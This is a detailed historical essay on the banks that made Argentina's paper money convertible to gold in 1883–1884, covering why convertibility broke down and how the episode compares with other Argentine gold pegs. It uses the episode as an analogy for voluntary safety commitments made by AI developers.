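# Argentina's gold convertibility of 1883–1884 and voluntary commitments among AI developers

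## What did Argentina's five banks promise in 1883, and who could hold them to it?

In July 1883 Argentina made its paper money exchangeable for gold at a fixed rate of one paper peso to one gold peso. The handful of banks that printed the notes were responsible for paying out the gold. They stopped after about seventeen months, and the government, which could not make them continue, approved the decision afterward. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently made promises that also depend largely on the companies themselves to keep. Many of these are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges a company to make. Some include a safety threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Does the Argentine episode help to predict whether such commitments hold without an enforcer,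 meaning a body that can prevent a breach or penalize the party responsible? The historians cited here wrote about money, and the link to AI is an inference added to their work. How strong that inference is depends first on exactly what the banks had promised, and to whom.

### How a gold promise works

A convertible banknote is a claim on the bank that printed it. The holder may exchange it there for gold, on demand and at a fixed rate called the peg. Convertibility is the bank's promise to make that exchange. A bank of issue is a bank legally allowed to print notes that circulate as money. Argentina had several in the 1880s, each with its own notes. Specie is gold and silver, in coin or bars.

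None of these banks had to hold a gold peso for every paper peso in circulation. Banks issued notes largely by lending them at interest, while gold in a vault earned nothing, so they held only enough gold to cover a fraction of their notes. That fraction is the reserve ratio, which is the specie a bank holds divided by the notes it has in circulation. A bank with 25 gold pesos and 100 pesos of notes in circulation has a reserve ratio of 25 per cent. This works as long as most people keep their notes. If the holders of more than a quarter of the notes ask for gold in the same week, the bank runs out, unless it can borrow gold or call in loans very fast.

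A bank may refuse to pay well before that point. Suspension is a bank's refusal, with or without legal permission, to pay gold for its notes, and resumption is the return to paying. During a suspension, the notes keep circulating at whatever value people will give them, and a gold peso usually costs more than one paper peso. The gold premium is the percentage by which the gold peso's price in paper exceeds par.

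The Argentine law used the idea of bimetallism. Under bimetallism, the law defines the unit of money in both gold and silver and fixes how much silver counts as equal to a given amount of gold.

### The money of the 1870s

Before the reform Argentina had no national money. Each province had its own, and the same money could be worth different amounts in two cities of one province. In *Argentine International Trade Under Inconvertible Paper Money 1880-1900*, which later historians still rely on, Williams (1920) counted four kinds of paper money in Buenos Aires alone. In the other provinces people used Chilean, Bolivian and Peruvian coins alongside notes issued by provinces, private bankers and even ordinary businesses. Merchants kept scales to check coins, and one notorious silver peso, the *melgarejo*, was about a fifth too light. A trader from Mendoza, in the far west, who wanted goods from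 the Atlantic side had to change his local paper into small Chilean coins, then into pesos, then into Bolivian coins at the river port of Rosario. Back home, he sold the goods for Mendoza paper.

This was perhaps more orderly than the trader would have noticed. *A Monetary Imbroglio*, a study of the inland provinces from 1826 to 1883, finds that Bolivian silver was the main currency there and that the country had three fairly distinct currency areas. The confusion would have been worst for someone crossing from one area into another.

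Most of the money was still paper. At the end of 1881, 882 million paper pesos were in circulation, each worth about four cents in gold. By 1865, 298 million had been outstanding, much of it printed by governments, above all that of Buenos Aires, to pay their armies when they could not raise enough in taxes or loans. Williams traces most of the later growth to the period 1867–1876, when the Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires ran an office that exchanged paper for gold at a fixed rate and issued many new notes, 420 million pesos of them by 1873. *Anchors Aweigh* (della Paolera and Taylor, 2001) reports an estimate by Pedro Agote, an Argentine official of the time, that the country's whole stock of currency was worth 56.1 million gold pesos, of which notes made up 41 million, coin in the banks 12.1 million, and coin held by the public 3 million.

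### The law of 1881 and the new notes

The constitution gave Congress the power to coin money and fix its value, which Santacreu Soler (2004), in *Unidad monetaria, vertebración territorial y conformación nacional*, treats as the legal root of the reform. Congress used this power on 5 November 1881, under President Julio A. Roca. Law 1130 created a gold peso of 1.6129 grams and a silver peso of 25 grams, both nine-tenths pure, so one gram of gold counted as 15.5 grams of silver. (Williams prints the ratio as 15.55, apparently a slip, since his coin weights give 15.5.) A pound sterling was worth 5.04 of the new gold pesos, and five French francs were worth exactly one. Santacreu Soler thinks the government wanted a gold coin close to the European ones to ease trade and attract foreign capital.

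The law provided for a mint. Once the mint had struck eight million gold pesos and four million silver pesos, foreign coins would no longer be legal tender. Banks of issue had two years to denominate their notes in the new unit.

After defining a coin, the government still had to deal with the 882 million old pesos in circulation, and it did so piecemeal. A separate law of September 1881 had ordered the Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires to retire its old notes within two years. The bank was by far the largest issuer, with over 600 million pesos outstanding. A decree of August 1882 told it to start before 1 July 1883, giving one new "metallic" note, payable in gold, for every twenty-five old pesos. This was the market rate, according to della Paolera in *Experimentos monetarios y bancarios en Argentina*, and also the rate the bank's exchange office had used between 1867 and 1876. In October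 1883 Congress extended the exchange to every bank of issue, and on 22 December the executive gave them six months to finish.

Measured in gold, the paper money in circulation had grown by between a half and three quarters by the end of 1884, and the banks had promised to redeem all of it at par. The number of pesos fell from 882 million to 61.7 million, which Williams calls extraordinary, but most of that drop came from the change of unit. At twenty-five old pesos to one new one, 882 million comes to about 35 million, and even Agote's higher valuation put the old notes at 41 million in gold.

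How long the promise ran depends on the start date. Della Paolera and Taylor count seventeen months from July 1883. Williams counts eighteen, explicitly from the day one bank, the Province's, began exchanging notes. Under the December decree, the finished system, with the old notes gone and only gold notes circulating, was not due until June 1884, about six months before the banks stopped paying.

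The American Bank Note Company printed the first new notes of the Banco Nacional in May 1883, for use throughout the republic. Graf's *The Paper Money of Argentina Monetary Law 1130 of November 5 1881* records that they were denominated in gold pesos. Numisquare's *1 peso de oro 1881*, a collectors' catalogue, transcribes a one-peso note of the Province's bank. The bank promises to pay the bearer, meaning whoever holds the note, one gold peso on sight, as fixed by the national law of November 1881.

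### Two metals in law, one in practice

A legal ratio between gold and silver holds only while it stays close to the market ratio. By 1883, Santacreu Soler reports, the price of silver in London had fallen almost 17 per cent from its level in the late 1860s. Under the law, one gram of gold in coin still equalled 15.5 grams of silver in coin. On the bullion market, it would have bought about 18 or 19 grams if the older price had been near the legal ratio. A dealer can profit from such a gap by buying silver, having the mint turn it into pesos, swapping the pesos for gold coins, shipping the gold abroad and starting again.

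Article 4 of the law allowed unlimited coinage of gold but capped silver at four pesos per inhabitant, according to Pontón (2013) in *El funcionamiento de la Caja de Conversión (1900-1929)*. For a population of about two and a half million, the cap was about ten million pesos. The mint had struck only 2.8 million silver pesos when it stopped, which Santacreu Soler dates to 1883 and Williams to 1884.

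Della Paolera and Taylor attribute the disappearance of silver to Gresham's law, the rule that money the law overvalues drives out money it undervalues. They point out that between 1881 and 1884 about as much silver left the country as the mint had coined. But Gresham's law seems a poor fit. The market price of silver was falling, so the legal ratio of 15.5 to one overvalued it, and by the textbook reasoning gold should have left instead. Old Bolivian and Peruvian coins may account for some of the silver exported, but the export figure is only a total and cannot confirm this. No one disputes that the country was bimetallic in law and ran on gold. The wording of the notes is consistent with this, since they promised gold and did not mention silver.

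Gold coin hardly circulated either. The mint never struck a one-peso gold piece, and it made only 430 two-and-a-half-peso coins. The ordinary gold coin was the *argentino*, worth five pesos. According to a mint report cited by Santacreu Soler, only a tenth of the population knew in 1884 that the *argentino* existed, and almost nobody used it outside Buenos Aires. A labourer with a one-peso note could not have exchanged it for an Argentine gold coin. In practice, the people who could test the promise were probably those with larger sums and a reason to want gold, such as importers with bills to pay in Europe.

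### The five banks and their reserves

Five banks had the right to issue the new notes. Della Paolera and Taylor class four of them as public, though the label is a little loose for the Banco Nacional. Private investors had founded it in 1872 with the national government as a minority shareholder, and the government bought another 60,000 shares as part of the reform. The fifth bank, Otero & Co., was a private firm in the inland city of Córdoba. Graf's *The Paper Money of Argentina 1861-1881* shows that its notes date back to 1866.

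Congress had set no minimum reserve. Della Paolera and Taylor call this a crucial omission because it left each bank with whatever reserve rule its own charter or board had set.

| Bank of issue | Owner | Specie to be held against notes | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Nacional | National government and private shareholders | 25% of notes; notes also limited to twice the bank's capital | Charter of 1872 |
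| Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires | Province | At least one third of notes | Motion of the board, March 1883 |
| Provincial Bank of Córdoba | Province | 45% of notes | The bank's own statutes |
| Provincial Bank of Santa Fe | Province | No fixed ratio; notes could grow "in proportion to its capital and resources" | The bank's own statutes |
| Otero & Co. | Private | No figure in della Paolera and Taylor | Unknown |

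The original charter of the Province's bank set no limit on the notes it could issue and required no particular assets to back them. Four months before convertibility began, the bank's directors passed a motion to raise its specie reserves to a third of its notes in circulation. No law required this, and presumably the directors could have reversed it with a later motion.

Della Paolera and Taylor judge these rules too weak by the standards of the time, comparing them with Britain's, which required full bullion backing for every additional note. The lower a bank's required reserve, the more it had to reduce its notes when gold left, at least if it meant to obey its charter. Suppose the Province's bank has 100 pesos of notes in circulation and 33.3 in gold, exactly its minimum. If holders exchange 10 pesos of notes for gold, the bank has 23.3 in gold against 90 in notes, a ratio of 26 per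 cent. To get back to one third, it has to withdraw another 20 pesos of notes, mostly by refusing to renew loans. Each gold peso that leaves therefore removes three pesos of notes from circulation. The figure is four under the Banco Nacional's 25 per cent rule, about 2.2 under Córdoba's 45 per cent rule, and one under the British rule.

The gold that backed the notes was also partly committed to other uses. The new coins were legal tender for every debt, so a bank could lend in coin and owe coin to its depositors. A bank also had little reason to hold more than its minimum, since the surplus earned nothing, and della Paolera and Taylor expect a profit-seeking bank to have treated the minimum as its target most of the time.

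By their estimates, the country's banks together held 20.7 million gold pesos in specie at the end of 1884, about one third of the 61.7 million pesos of notes. On average, that was enough to satisfy the reserve rule of the Banco Nacional or of the Province's bank. Yet the banks had stopped paying gold in the last days of that December. The total doesn't show how the gold was spread among the banks, so any one of them may have been well short. Even so, it looks as though banks could keep roughly to their reserve rules and still break the promise those rules were meant to protect.

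### Where the first gold came from

Much of the gold came from foreign loans. To supply the banks with gold for convertibility, the national government and the province of Santa Fe sold bonds with a face value of 26.6 million gold pesos between 1881 and 1885. Williams gives the cash raised as 22.7 million in one place and 22.3 million in another.

The banks got the money in different ways. The national government owed the Province's bank for loans dating from the Paraguayan War of the 1860s and the financial crisis of the mid-1870s, and it sold two issues of 6 per cent bonds, about 11 million pesos at face value, to repay part of the debt. It bought the 60,000 Banco Nacional shares with a 5 per cent loan of 8.4 million. Investors at home had turned that loan down in 1882, but the government sold it in England in 1884 for 7.3 million. Santa Fe raised 7.2 million at face value through a New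 York house, Morton Bliss & Co., to retire an older debt and increase the capital of its provincial bank.

The timing and cost of this borrowing affected what the promise was worth. Some of the gold came late. The English loan dates from 1884, and Santa Fe sold the second part of its bonds in October of that year, about two months before convertibility ended. Interest and repayment on these loans came to almost 1.5 million gold pesos a year, between 6 and 7 per cent of the cash raised, and most of it was due to creditors abroad. Williams thought the country could have carried this burden if it had been the only one.

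Specie in the banks rose from 12.1 million gold pesos at the end of 1881, by Agote's figure, to 19.5 million at the end of 1883, by della Paolera and Taylor's estimate. The increase is much smaller than the sum raised. Late loans explain part of the gap, and the repayment of Santa Fe's old debt explains a little more.

### A duty in law, with the means left to the banks

The peg was a legal duty. The sources do not support reading it as a pact among five banks that failed because nobody policed it. The Central Bank of Argentina's *Argentinos oro (1881-1896)* says Law 1130 of 1881 made the currency convertible into gold. According to Williams, the 1881 law established the currency unit, and the obligation to redeem notes in gold at par came with the law of October 1883. On either account, Congress had legislated the peg, and a bank that wanted to keep issuing notes had no choice about the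 rate.

Each bank owed gold to the bearers of its own notes. The banks did not promise anything to each other. Neither Williams nor della Paolera and Taylor describe a common reserve or an agreement by one bank to lend gold to another in trouble.

The law left the banks to decide how to keep the promise: how much gold to hold, how many notes to issue, whom to lend to and when to stop. The closest thing to a voluntary commitment here is the motion that the directors in Buenos Aires passed in March 1883. An AI developer that publishes a safety threshold generally chooses both the promise and the means of keeping it, while the Argentine banks chose only the means. Any comparison must account for this difference, which is troubling for voluntary commitments because the banks stopped paying even though a statute backed their promise.

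Even the number five is uncertain. Williams dates the restriction to five banks to the decree of 22 December 1883, while della Paolera and Taylor describe it as a provision of the 1881 law. The wording of that law, Law 1130, would settle the matter, but among the secondary accounts Williams's dating is more believable. Della Paolera and Taylor's only reference for the restriction is the page of Williams that gives the decree. Also, by Williams's summary, the 1881 law required the existing banks of issue to renew their notes within two years, which would make little sense if it had also taken the right to issue notes away from all but five of them. If Williams is right, nothing confined the new notes to these banks during the first half-year of convertibility. The list also changed afterwards. Santacreu Soler counts four authorised banks, and Williams's list of the banks the government excused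 from paying gold in 1885 includes a firm from Tucumán, Muñoz, Rodríguez & Co., and leaves out Otero.

The government created a Bureau of Inspection of Banks under the ministry of finance to secure compliance. It had a precedent in Córdoba, where provincial inspectors had stamped their approval on the back of every note authorised to circulate. Inspection can catch a bank that prints too much or misreports the gold in its vault. But Williams mentions no penalty that the bureau could impose on a bank that refused to pay out gold, and it is hard to think of one that would have helped. A fine would have taken money from a bank already short of it. Withdrawing the Province's bank's right of issue would have undermined the notes that most people in Buenos Aires held.

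The government was also badly placed to be strict with the banks. It was a large shareholder in one of the banks it inspected and still in debt to another, since the reform loans had paid off only about 11 million of the 17.6 million pesos it owed to the Province's bank. Three of the banks, including the Province's, answered to provincial governments that had their own uses for credit. Della Paolera and Taylor conclude that the national government had no institutional power over the monetary system and could do little beyond exhorting the banks. The bureau's inspectors could report that a bank was losing gold, but the bureau couldn't stop the loss because it had no gold of its own to lend and no authority over how much each bank lent and issued.

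## How did convertibility break down in 1884?

Convertibility lasted through only one full calendar year, 1884. That year Argentina had to pay much more abroad than it earned and borrowed there, and people turned to the banks for gold to cover the shortfall. The banks met this demand for a time, some perhaps for longer than others, and in January 1885 the government released them from their promise to exchange notes for gold. Historians agree on these events but disagree about when the largest bank stopped paying out gold and why the gold ran short.

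### The foreign account turns

The loans for the banks were a small part of Argentina's borrowing. By Williams's count, the national and provincial governments sold foreign bonds with a face value of 101 million gold pesos from 1881 to 1885, and only about a quarter of this was for the currency reform. Another 53 million was for railways, and 21.5 million was for La Plata, the new capital that the province of Buenos Aires built after the national government took over its old one. Foreign investors also put 44 million into private ventures, mostly railways.

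New loans helped Argentina pay for imports and for the interest on older loans, which could work only while enough new money arrived. By 1884 European lenders were growing wary of a country that borrowed so often. Congress had authorised two loans totalling 42 million pesos for harbour and sanitary works, but when the government tried to sell the bonds that year, investors took only 14 million. The government received 11.4 million in cash and spent it on state railways instead.

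Williams's estimates of the country's foreign account, in millions of gold pesos, run as follows.

| | 1882 | 1883 | 1884 | 1885 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 60.4 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 83.9 |
| New foreign borrowing | 25.3 | 47.4 | 39.7 | 38.7 |
| Imports | 61.2 | 80.4 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| Interest and repayment abroad | 15.7 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 22.6 |
| Balance | +8.7 | +7.7 | −13.9 | +7.8 |

The balance worsened by 21.5 million pesos from 1883 to 1884. (Williams prints a surplus of 7.8 million for 1883, but his own entries give 7.7 million.) Imports rose by 13.6 million, debt payments rose by 8.1 million and new borrowing fell by 7.7 million, while exports grew by 7.8 million and partly offset these changes. Lenders' reluctance therefore did less damage than the growth of imports. About a fifth of the imports in 1884 were iron, machinery and building materials, many of which the borrowers had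 bought in Europe with the loans. Those purchases count as both borrowing and imports, so they cancel out in the balance.

The entry for debt payments looks a little odd because it jumps by 8 million in 1884 and drops by 5 million in 1885, although the foreign debt was growing throughout. Uneven repayments of principal may explain this. If the payments had risen in a straight line from 1883 to 1885, the deficit for 1884 would have been a little over 7 million pesos, about half of Williams's figure. Cortés Conde, in *La deuda pública externa argentina, 1880-1906*, puts debt payments in 1884 at only 17 per cent of export earnings, or about 11.6 million. Williams includes the returns on private foreign investment, but Cortés Conde counts only public debt, partly because private claims often had no fixed date of payment and so did not necessarily add to the demand for foreign money. The strain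 may therefore have been smaller than Williams's deficit of 13.9 million suggests. It is hard to doubt that there was a strain, given what happened to the exchange rate once the banks stopped supporting it.

### How a deficit becomes a demand for gold

An importer in Buenos Aires who owed £1,000 in Liverpool normally bought a bill of exchange instead of sending gold. The bill was a written order for someone in London to pay pounds on a set date. Exporters could sell these bills because foreign customers owed them pounds, and governments and railway companies could sell them because the proceeds of their loans were held in London. Bills were plentiful and cheap when exports and new loans exceeded imports and debt payments, but in 1884 there were too few bills to meet demand.

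Convertibility limited how expensive bills of exchange could get. At the legal rate of 5.04 gold pesos to the pound, a peso was worth 47.6 pence. Because shipping gold cost money, an importer would accept a slightly worse rate on a bill, down to 46 pence to the peso, which Williams calls the gold export point. Below that, it was cheaper to exchange paper pesos for gold at par at a bank and ship the gold. Any part of the deficit that bills could not cover therefore drew on the banks' gold.

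The law did not require the bank to withdraw the notes it redeemed, as Regalsky (2025) points out in *Una experiencia latinoamericana*, so they returned to circulation and fed the demand for gold. Suppose a bank pays out 100 gold pesos for 100 pesos in notes. If it lends those notes to another customer instead of cancelling them, that customer can exchange them for another 100 gold pesos the next week, and the bank can lose gold repeatedly to the same notes.

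President Roca told Congress in May 1885 that the Banco Nacional and the Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires had paid out 77 million pesos by the end of 1884 in redeeming notes and selling foreign exchange. Notes in the whole country totaled only 61.7 million pesos. But the 77 million is a gross figure that includes foreign exchange as well as gold. The banks were presumably also taking in gold and bills in ordinary business, so their net loss was much smaller.

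### Did the Province's bank stop in June?

Williams writes that the Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires stopped paying gold in June 1884 and that the Banco Nacional continued alone for another seven months. His only source is an 1898 article by W. I. Buchanan, a former United States minister to Argentina. Della Paolera and Taylor do not mention a stop in June. They write that the banks of issue, as a group, refused gold from late December 1884, which is how they arrive at seventeen months of convertibility.

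The difference matters because the Province's bank was the largest issuer. If Buchanan is right, all the banks kept the peg together for only about a year, and the largest dropped out in the month when the last of the old notes were due to go out of circulation. On that account, convertibility lasted until December only because one bank kept paying out gold for notes.

Later historians have not settled when convertibility ended. Cortés Conde (1995), in *Money and Banking in XIX Century Argentina*, writes that the banks asked the government to excuse them from conversion and that it did so in January 1885. He mentions no earlier stop. Regalsky dates the end to the beginning of 1885, and della Paolera to the end of December. All three describe the system as a whole, so their silence about one bank in June is weak evidence against Buchanan. Williams also treats paper as convertible until December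 1884, apparently because the Banco Nacional was still converting it, and sees no conflict with the June date.

Cortés Conde's reserve figures give Buchanan some indirect support. Between 1883 and 1884, specie at the Province's bank fell only from 7.6 million pesos to 6.8 million, while at the Banco Nacional it fell from 6.5 million to 80,000. The banks would probably not have ended so far apart if both had kept paying out gold through the same drain. The gap is roughly what one would expect if the Province's bank had stopped in June and the Banco Nacional had carried on. The figures don't prove this, because the Province's bank may have called in loans sooner or received more of the gold that the government was repaying.

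There is also some evidence that the Province's bank had not already stopped paying. Both banks petitioned the government for relief around the end of the year, and a bank that had already suspended would have had less need to ask, though it might still have wanted legal protection. A suspended bank's notes would also normally fall below par, but Williams reports no discount on paper before January 1885. If the Banco Nacional accepted the other bank's notes at par, that would explain the lack of a discount and help to explain the Banco Nacional's losses. The Province's bank may also have suspended only partially, paying some customers and putting off others.

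The June date seems more likely than not, but it rests on one late witness. If it is correct, the bank that broke its promise still had gold in its vault at the end of the year, while the bank that kept the promise longest had almost none. Neither Buchanan nor Williams draws a lesson from that. For promises among AI developers, it would be the most worrying detail, because it suggests that when nobody can penalise a breach, a developer that keeps its promise after the others have stopped may end up worse off than if it had stopped with them.

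### The Banco Nacional's defence

According to Williams, the Banco Nacional kept redeeming notes at par from June onwards and also sold bills of exchange below the market price, accepting paper pesos for them as though they were gold. To get pounds to sell, it borrowed in Europe on uncovered credits, with no funds there to back them, and paid interest on what it drew.

An importer who owed £1,000 paid about 5,040 paper pesos for a bill at par. If the bank had not intervened and the peso had fallen to, say, 40 pence, the same bill would have cost 6,000 pesos, or 960 more. By selling the bill at par, the bank took on a debt of £1,000 in Europe. If the peso later fell to 40 pence or lower, the bank would need at least 6,000 pesos to repay that debt, having received only 5,040 for the bill.

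The size of the bank's discount from the market price is less clear than Williams suggests. As long as anyone could exchange a note for gold at par and ship the gold, the price of bills could not rise above par by much more than the cost of shipping. If the bank's price was far below the open market's, the bank was paying out gold less freely than he implies. Perhaps he means the price that would have prevailed if the bank had stopped, since he sometimes writes of what the peso "would have brought".

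The official Pedro Agote thought the operation was unprecedented in the history of commerce and credited it with saving merchants from a disastrous crisis. He was not a detached observer, since, according to Regalsky, he headed the office responsible for the inspectors of the banks of issue.

The defence helps to explain why the trade statistics show no net outflow of gold in a year with a deficit of 13.9 million pesos. They record 4.5 million in gold exports and 4.9 million in gold imports. The Banco Nacional's European credits covered part of the deficit. Argentine holders of bonds and other securities also shipped them to Europe in large quantities, which raised pounds without moving any gold.

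Borrowing to defend a peg can make sense if the trouble is brief, and in this case it was. European cereal prices rose suddenly in 1885, exports grew by almost 16 million pesos, and by Williams's figures the foreign account was back in surplus that year. But the recovery came after the peso had fallen, and a cheaper peso may have contributed to it by raising what exporters earned in paper, so it is not clear that the bank gave up a few months too soon. The bank's directors also could not have known in December that grain prices were about to rise.

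### The government legalises the stop

In December 1884 the Banco Nacional asked the government for help. The government required the banks of issue to report the value of their notes in circulation, and the reported total was 61.7 million pesos. Della Paolera and Taylor date the banks' refusal to pay gold at par to the last days of December. A series of decrees in January 1885 suspended convertibility for two years.

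The January decrees also fixed the quantity of notes each bank could issue, with 28 million for the Banco Nacional, and set up a board of inspectors to watch for excess. In March another decree declared the notes *curso forzoso*, or forced currency, which people had to accept as money although the banks no longer had to redeem it. The government also let the banks sell their remaining specie for foreign trade if they replaced it within two years. Congress approved the decrees in October 1885 and doubled the Banco Nacional's allowance of notes. Williams dates the approval to the 5th, while Graf, in *The Paper Money of Argentina*, attributes it to a law of the 14th. The banks never went back to paying gold at the old rate.

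The decrees authorized a suspension that had already begun. If della Paolera and Taylor are right about December, the banks were in breach for days or weeks before the decrees. If Buchanan is right about June, the Province's bank was in breach for about seven months, and Williams records no penalty.

Once the Banco Nacional stopped supporting the peso, it fell from the gold export point of 46 pence to about 34. It reached its low of 29 pence between late March and the second week of April. At that rate, a debt of £1,000 cost almost 8,300 paper pesos to repay. From April, merchants bought gold to pay for foreign exchange and used paper for business at home. The gold premium averaged 37 per cent over 1885.

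Depositors lost as well. Since the 1860s the Province's bank had kept separate accounts in metal and in paper, and had promised to repay each deposit in the kind of money the customer had brought. Cortés Conde thinks this promise had drawn large amounts of hoarded gold and silver into the bank. After the reform the banks held all deposits in the new gold peso, so when the government suspended convertibility, the suspension covered metal deposits as well as notes. A customer who had deposited 1,000 pesos in gold could now claim only 1,000 pesos in paper, which would buy back about 730 gold pesos at the average premium for 1885. Cortés Conde calls this a serious attack on property rights, and finds that people still remembered it when the banks tried to attract deposits before the crisis of 1890.

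### How much gold was left

The average cover of about one third at the end of 1884 is misleading because it counts specie from the whole domestic financial system. The 20.7 million pesos in della Paolera and Taylor's estimate includes specie held by banks that issued no notes and so had none to redeem in gold.

Cortés Conde's table gives the specie held by the two official banks each year, and the January decrees put the Banco Nacional's notes at 28 million pesos. Regalsky reports that the Province's bank remained the largest issuer until 1887, so its notes must have come to between 28 million and 33.7 million pesos, the total left for all banks of issue other than the Banco Nacional. This rough estimate assumes that the decrees matched each bank's actual circulation.

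| | Specie, 1883 | Specie, 1884 | Notes, end of 1884 | Specie as share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires | 7.6 | 6.8 | 28 to 33.7 | 20 to 24% |
| Banco Nacional | 6.5 | 0.08 | 28 | 0.3% |
| All other banks | 5.4 | 13.8 | up to 5.7 | not meaningful |
| Total | 19.5 | 20.7 | 61.7 | 34% |

Both official banks ended the year with less specie than their own rules required. The Banco Nacional should have held 7 million pesos against its notes and had 80,000. The Province's bank had set itself a minimum of one third, or at least 9.3 million, and had 6.8 million. Together they held specie worth 11 per cent of all the notes in the country. That ratio overstates their cover, because depositors also had a claim on the specie. The two banks' specie came to less than 5 per cent of the whole money supply, which had reached 144 million pesos by Cortés Conde's figures.

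Much of the gold that left the two official banks in 1884 seems to have stayed in Argentina, in the vaults of private banks. The official banks lost 7.2 million pesos of specie during the year, while the rest of the banking system gained 8.4 million. The row for all other banks is a remainder, obtained by subtracting one historian's figures from those of two others, so small differences in coverage could distort it, but the change is large. Some of the gain may be gold that Santa Fe raised by selling bonds for its provincial bank that October, though the bonds brought in only about 1.7 million. If much of the gold stayed in the country, that would fit the trade statistics, which show almost no net outflow of gold. It would also fit Cortés Conde's account of the last months, in which people saw the reserves falling, concluded that the banks would not be able to pay and hurried to withdraw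 their gold.

Della Paolera wrote in the Spanish article that the banks were unable to sell gold at par to everyone who wanted it, while the later book with Taylor describes them as refusing to. Each description may be right for a different bank. The Banco Nacional could not have kept paying out of its own vault for another week. The Province's bank still had several million pesos of specie, which its directors chose to keep, whether they decided this in June or in December.

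### Borrowing, notes or rules

Williams has no doubt that heavy foreign borrowing caused the breakdown. In his account, the borrowing raised the interest bill and increased imports, the resulting deficit pushed down the exchange rate, and the banks used up their resources resisting the fall. President Roca seems to have thought much the same. He told Congress in May 1885 that things would return to normal if individuals, the nation and the provinces economised and gave up loans and large public works for a year or two.

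Williams was arguing against Martínez and Lewandowski, who, in a well-known book on the Argentine economy, blamed the printing of too much paper money. They pointed out that in 1885 harvests were abundant, prices abroad were satisfactory and the country was not at war. This is a poor argument against Williams because his explanation does not need a failed harvest. Exports rose in 1884, and the country ran a deficit because imports and debt payments rose faster.

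Williams's reply to them is not much better. He concluded that excess paper could not have been to blame because he found no record of any new issue of notes between the exchange of the old paper in 1883 and the end of convertibility. But such a record would have been a law or decree authorising an issue, and the banks did not need one to lend out more notes. His own totals suggest that the quantity of paper grew, since the notes in circulation at the end of 1884 were worth far more in gold, at par, than the old paper they had replaced. According to Cortés Conde, the banks issued notes even while their reserves fell, and the money supply, including deposits, grew from 116 million to 144 million in 1884 alone. Pontón also dates the issue of poorly backed paper to shortly before the suspension. No yearly count separates the notes of 1883 from those of 1884, so the timing remains uncertain,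 but it is hard to believe that the quantity of paper stayed the same.

The two explanations are also less opposed than Williams and his opponents supposed. Governments sold bonds in Europe, and some of the gold they raised went to the official banks as reserves. The banks then expanded their lending, partly because they had this gold, as Cortés Conde notes. Some borrowers presumably spent the money on imported goods. If so, foreign loans and new notes were two stages of the same expansion, and both added to the imports that eventually had to be paid for in gold.

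Other explanations deserve less weight. Graf attributes the suspension to the changing price of silver, which seems unlikely because the notes promised gold and the mint had stopped coining silver by then. Gerchunoff, Rocchi and Rossi stress the financial rivalry between the national government and the province of Buenos Aires in *Desorden y progreso. Las crisis económicas argentinas, 1870-1905*, which Belini discusses in a review of the same title. This rivalry might explain why two banks with different owners did not defend the peg together, though not why importers wanted gold in 1884.

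The remaining factor is the rules governing the banks. Della Paolera and Taylor stress how little gold the banks had to hold, while Cortés Conde stresses that no regulation made them withdraw notes when gold left. The second point seems to me more important, because the 1884 deficit of 13.9 million pesos was nearly as large as the 14.1 million in specie that the two official banks held between them at the end of 1883. Paying it all in gold would have almost emptied them, even if they had started the year well above their minimum reserves.

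Obeying the reserve rules would have required severe cuts in the note issue. If the banks of issue had started with 61.7 million pesos in notes and a third of that in gold, then lost 13.9 million in gold, they would have had to cut their notes to about 20 million to get back to one third. Under the British rule of full backing for each additional note, the same loss would have cut them to about 48 million. These figures overstate the cuts needed, since people with less credit buy fewer imports and the deficit would have shrunk. Even so, the directors would have had to refuse loans to merchants, landowners and the governments that owned their banks in the middle of a boom, and someone would have had to make them do it.

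## Did the lack of a central authority cause the collapse?

The lack of a central authority probably did not cause the collapse on its own. Argentina tied its paper money to gold four times between 1867 and 1929, and every attempt ended in suspension, although in three of them one institution issued all or nearly all of the notes. The attempt by the five banks in 1883–1884 was the shortest, as one would expect if divided control was the problem, but the next shortest was under a central issuer with a strict gold rule.

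| Peg | Who issued notes | Reserve rule | How long it lasted | Shock | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange office, 1867–1876 | Bank of the Province of Buenos Aires, with small issues by other banks | Full gold for the office's notes; one third for the bank's "metallic notes" | Nine years | Gold outflow from 1873; civil war in 1874 | Office stopped paying gold in May 1876 |
| Five banks, 1883–1884 | Each bank for itself | 25 to 45% where a bank had a fixed ratio; no national minimum | Seventeen or eighteen months | Foreign payments deficit of 1884 | Banks stopped paying; government approved in January 1885 |
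| Currency board, 1899–1914 | Conversion Office | Full gold for each new note; none at first for old notes | Almost fifteen years | Run on the banks as the First World War began | Government suspended payment in August 1914 |
| Return to gold, 1927–1929 | Conversion Office | Full gold for each new note | About two years | Withdrawals of deposits and gold | Office stopped paying gold in December 1929 |

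### One issuer inside one bank

The first of these pegs began in 1867, two years late. In 1864 the national government and the Province's bank had agreed to make paper money convertible from July 1865, but according to della Paolera and Taylor nobody had worked out where the gold would come from. During the delay, the bank prepared by halving its paper loans. The peso rose, real interest rates reached 29 per cent in 1866, and exporters, who earned gold and paid their costs in paper, demanded a fixed rate to stop the peso's rise.

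The exchange office, which traded paper for gold and gold for paper at 25 to one, opened in February 1867 as a separate division of the bank. Williams treats the 420 million pesos it had issued by 1873 as part of an enormous growth in paper. But the office then held 16.9 million gold pesos, worth about 420 million in paper at that rate, so it seems to have had full gold cover for the notes it had issued. The 298 million pesos already in circulation had no gold cover, which brought the cover for all notes down to about 59 per cent, still well above what any of the banks had in 1884.

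The weakness was that the law also let the bank print up to 100 million pesos of "metallic notes" with specie behind only a third of them. This mattered little in the good years. Della Paolera and Taylor attribute 68 per cent of the growth in base money (roughly, notes held by the public and the banks) between 1868 and 1872 to gold arriving at the office, and only 17 per cent to metallic notes. They write that when gold began to leave in 1873, the bank issued more metallic notes to replace the money being lost. This kept the bank open, but it also gave people new notes to exchange for gold. The bank's reserves fell from 20 per cent of deposits in 1872 to 3 per cent in 1876.

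Williams mostly blames the province, which "could not keep its hands off the accumulated gold." A law of June 1873 took three million gold pesos out of the office, but that was less than a fifth of the gold, so the withdrawal can't explain the collapse by itself. The bank also lent heavily to the national government, which fought a civil war in 1874 and came close to bankruptcy, and those loans may explain much of the rest.

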